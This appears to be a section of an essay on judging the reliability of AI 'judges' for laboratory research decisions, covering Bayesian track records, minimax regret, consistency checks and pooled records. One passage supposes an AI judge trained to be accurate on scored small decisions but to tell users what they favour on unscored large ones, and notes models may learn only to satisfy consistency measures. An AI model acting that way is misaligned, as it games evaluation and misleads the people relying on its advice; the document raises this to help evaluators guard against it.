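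Debate's failures on questions with known answers are probably a better guide to how it will work on strategic questions than its successes are. If a judge changes its verdict on a factual question when the debaters speak in the opposite order, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be steadier on a harder question. A laboratory can check for this on its own strategic questions by comparing the verdicts from both orders, without waiting for outcomes.

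## How should a judge be used whose skill cannot yet be shown?

A laboratory that must choose a research direction next month can't wait 32 years for 153 results. It can still ask whose advice is most likely to be right today without settling whether any judge's skill is proven. Daigle similarly argued, about election forecasts, that people make most decisions with less certainty than science requires.

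### Seven out of ten again

Take the judge who got seven of ten calls right, a record that a coin-flipper would match or beat 17% of the time. Suppose the laboratory believes that the judge is either right 70% of the time or guessing, and that before seeing the record it considers the two equally likely. Each right call is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from the 70% judge as from the guesser, and each wrong call is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. For the whole record, the ratio is

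1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.28

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the laboratory multiplies its prior odds (its odds before seeing the record) by this number. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.28 to 1, which is a probability of about 70% that the judge is skilled. The judge's expected accuracy on the next call is then

0.695 × 70% + 0.305 × 50% ≈ 64%

The record is not significant, but the laboratory should still expect this judge to be right 64% of the time, 14 percentage points better than a coin flip. Adding a third, equally likely kind of judge who is right 30% of the time would lower the 64% only to 63%, because such a judge would seldom get seven calls right.

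The answer depends heavily on the prior odds that a judge is skilled. If the laboratory thinks only one judge in ten is skilled, those odds are 1 to 9. The same record raises them to about 1 to 4, so the probability of skill is 20% and the expected accuracy is 54%.

| Right calls out of ten | Chance that a guesser does at least as well | Next-call accuracy, prior odds 1 to 1 | Next-call accuracy, prior odds 1 to 9 |
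|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| 7 | 17% | 64% | 54% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 67% | 57% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 69% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 69% | 65% |

With either prior, the judge is a better guide than a coin. But if the laboratory's own researchers are right 60% of the time, the laboratory should prefer the judge to them only after at least seven right calls out of ten if the prior odds are even, or nine out of ten if they are 1 to 9.

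More results will eventually bring the conclusions from the two priors together, but slowly. If the judge is right 70% of the time, it takes about 27 more usable decisions on average to make up for prior odds that are nine times worse. At 4.8 usable decisions a year, that is more than five years. A laboratory should therefore write down its prior and the reasons for it before looking at the record, since it could otherwise choose a prior that justifies the judge it already likes.

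### Following the better record

A decision-maker can also choose without a prior by using the minimax-regret rule. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that hypothesis tests are a poor guide to choices. Their usual error rates are conventions with no justification in the theory, and they don't account for the size of the loss from each error. Standard tests also compare only two options, while a decision-maker often has several. Manski prefers to use regret, the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. The minimax-regret rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

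The difference can be large. Manski and Tetenov (2019), in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment*, re-examined a trial that compared removing melanoma patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. The investigators enrolled 1,939 patients, having calculated that they needed about that many for an 83% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in survival. They therefore accepted a 17% risk of missing a five-point loss, which is a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that doctors who simply chose the treatment with the better average result could achieve the same regret with 488 patients, even allowing for the surgery's main side effect.

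The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that has a judge's record on ten resolved research decisions and would otherwise flip a coin. If it follows the judge only after a statistically significant record of nine or more right, its average loss is largest, at 19 percentage points of accuracy, when the judge is right about 77% of the time. The laboratory would reject such a judge 71% of the time and lose 27 points whenever it did. If it instead follows any judge who gets six or more right, and tosses a coin after exactly five, its average loss is never more than about 2.7 points.

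The lenient rule does so well here because following a guesser does no harm if the alternative is also guessing. Replacing researchers who are right 60% of the time with a guesser would lower the chance of being right on each decision by ten percentage points.

When there are only two candidates, the better one usually has the better record. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) reports that in a 100-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points has about a 75% chance of beating one who is off by 20. If the difference is ten points instead of five, the chance is about 92%.

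Health economists make the same argument about treatments. According to *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, the choice should depend only on each treatment's average net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. *Decision curve analysis* notes that choosing between two reasonable drugs may not require a significance test, but that doctors would consider only drugs that trials have already shown to work. An untested AI judge has not met that standard, so a laboratory has less reason to trust it with an important decision than to trust whichever of two experienced researchers seems better.

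### When the stakes are unequal

Aldous and Bruss use the example of a couple choosing a wedding venue months ahead. They would prefer the outdoor venue if it stays dry and the indoor one if it rains. The two venues are equally good choices at some probability of rain, which depends only on how much the couple would mind each mistake. A better forecast helps them only if it moves their estimate across that probability.

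A laboratory has a critical probability too. Suppose it is working on direction B and the judge recommends A. If A really is better, switching gains an amount G, and if it isn't, switching loses an amount L. Switching pays on average if the probability that A is better is above

L/(G + L)

If the gain and loss are equal, the critical probability is 50%, and the laboratory should follow the judge who got seven out of ten right under either prior, unless it has other reasons to prefer B. If the loss is twice the gain, the critical probability is 67%, and neither 64% nor 54% is enough. If the loss is three times the gain, the critical probability is 75%, and the laboratory should not switch even if a longer record established that the judge is right 70% of the time.

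Irreversible commitments often carry a small chance of a large loss. If a laboratory closes a research group, it may be unable to rehire the people or recover what they knew. Aldous and Bruss explicitly leave unlikely events with large consequences out of their analysis, and a short record provides little evidence about them. Even if a judge's first ten decisions all avoided disaster, the risk could be as high as 26% per decision, because at that risk ten decisions in a row would still avoid disaster about 5% of the time.

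An unproven judge is better used for reversible choices. The laboratory can give the judge's preferred direction a small budget for six months and withdraw it if the work goes badly. But this protects the laboratory only if problems appear within six months, so funding a programme whose problems show only in its final year is not a reversible choice in practice.

The Bayesian calculation also assumes that nobody selected or trained the judge to produce a good record. If a developer picked the best of 20 judges, a record of seven correct calls out of ten should hardly change the laboratory's prior odds, because the best of 20 guessers would get at least seven right 98% of the time.

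Training might lead an AI judge to be accurate on small experiments that someone will score, but to recommend whatever its users already favour on large programmes that nobody will score. Its record would look excellent because it contains only scored decisions. If a developer may have optimised a judge in this way, a good record on small decisions is not enough to justify a large commitment.

### What can be checked without outcomes

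A laboratory can check immediately whether a judge contradicts itself. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took forecasting questions, generated logically related ones, and put each to a model separately. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, someone can bet against each party for 40 cents. At least one bet must pay a dollar, so the bettor makes at least 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues used this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency on ten checks.

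One check is whether a judge's conditional probabilities are consistent with its other estimates. A judge who gives direction A a 40% chance of success, and B a 50% chance if A succeeds, should give a 20% chance that both succeed. Models that did better on this check also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the models that contradicted themselves less were, if anything, less accurate.

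Easy consistency checks may not distinguish between judges, since most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* did very well on two simple ones. Harder checks still expose contradictions in recent models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.3%, which sum to 78.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%. Such contradictions allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model and 20% for the least. The models' rankings on consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91.

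A laboratory that wants to find contradictions should also ask related questions in separate sessions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, the model they studied most closely became almost perfectly consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to the prompt. The same model became significantly less consistent when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. A laboratory can reverse the order of the options, or tell the judge that the research director already favours A, and see whether the verdict changes.

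Such tests can put an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. If a judge changes its verdict when the options swap places, one of its two verdicts is right, so it averages 50% on that question. A judge that does this on 30% of questions can be right at most 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85% of the time. If it does so on 60% of questions, the limit is 70%. A judge that never changes its verdict has no such limit, but it could still be wrong every time.

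Checking a judge's reasons takes more work. Experts can check factual claims one at a time, such as whether an earlier experiment found what the judge says it found, or whether the budget would cover the computing. The laboratory can also plant a false claim in the material and see whether the judge notices. Asking experts whether the whole argument is convincing is less useful, because persuasiveness was almost unrelated to accuracy in the ForeSci backtest.

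### What passing leaves unproven

A judge can pass consistency checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar stress that "coherence is not accuracy" and give the example of a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

Andrews (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Revealed Rationality*, a separate paper on testing whether a model's choices, as well as its probabilities, are consistent. Andrews explains that passing every such test shows only that some set of beliefs and goals could account for the model's answers, and that "both could be terrible".

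Removing contradictions doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first forecast, which was correct, wrong.

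In their experiments, two methods removed every contradiction they measured, but one made the Brier score 4% worse while the other improved it by 2.8%. Their own method trained a model to read the forecaster's reasoning and revise related forecasts together. It removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when the model couldn't see the reasoning. This suggests that a judge's reasons can help show which of two contradictory forecasts to change.

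Training can also improve a judge's results on some consistency checks and worsen them on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, a forecasting model's violations fell by 75% on one check but rose by 46% on the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn only to satisfy the measure. A laboratory should therefore keep some of its checks secret from the judge's developer. It can reasonably use the checks to reject careless judges, but passing them should raise its estimate of a judge's skill only slightly.

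### A record worth starting now

For each decision, before anyone knows the outcome, the laboratory should write down the options, the judge's verdict and probability, a simple baseline forecast, and the exact version of any AI model it used. The baseline matters because a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass some calibration tests. The laboratory should also record verdicts that it overruled, or the record will cover only cases where the judge agreed with the people in charge.

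Every question needs a fixed scoring date. Otherwise staff may count successes as soon as they happen and leave slow failures open for years. Registering questions in advance also makes it harder to leave out failures. If a judge is right half the time by guessing and the laboratory drops a third of the wrong calls, the judge will appear to be right 60% of the time.

Pooling records could shorten the wait. Ten organisations with 4.8 usable decisions a year each would together produce 48 a year and reach 153 in a little over three years, rather than 32 years, though the last results could take up to three more years to arrive. Every judge should answer every organisation's questions, because a judge tested only on one organisation's decisions would still have a short record. The article on Metaculus' simulation of two forecasters ends with a similar wish, that the major forecasting platforms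 would share their questions and build a common database of track records.

Common questions also make it easier to compare an AI judge with people. The earlier comparison required about 280 decisions, which ten organisations could collect in about six years, while one organisation would need nearly 60 years.

These estimates assume that the decisions are independent. With a correlation of even 0.01 between results, a pooled record of any size would provide less evidence than 153 independent decisions. Pooling decisions from organisations that work on different problems would therefore help more than pooling them from ten laboratories that all make the same bet on when capable AI will arrive.

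Logging rejected options becomes more valuable in a pool, because another member may have tried what one laboratory turned down. At the earlier example's rates, ten laboratories would have 12 direct comparisons a year instead of 1.2, and could collect 153 comparisons in about 13 years instead of 128 years. Competitors who don't want to reveal their plans could give sealed entries to a third party and release them after the scoring date. The judges would still have to see the questions, so the most sensitive decisions would probably stay out of the pool.

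A shared record would also help in judging AI models, which are replaced often. If results take two years on average, ten organisations would have about 96 questions open at any time that will eventually give a usable result. A new model could answer all of them on the day of its release and have its results within three years. It would have more information than judges who answered earlier, so a fair comparison would require them to update their forecasts on the same day.
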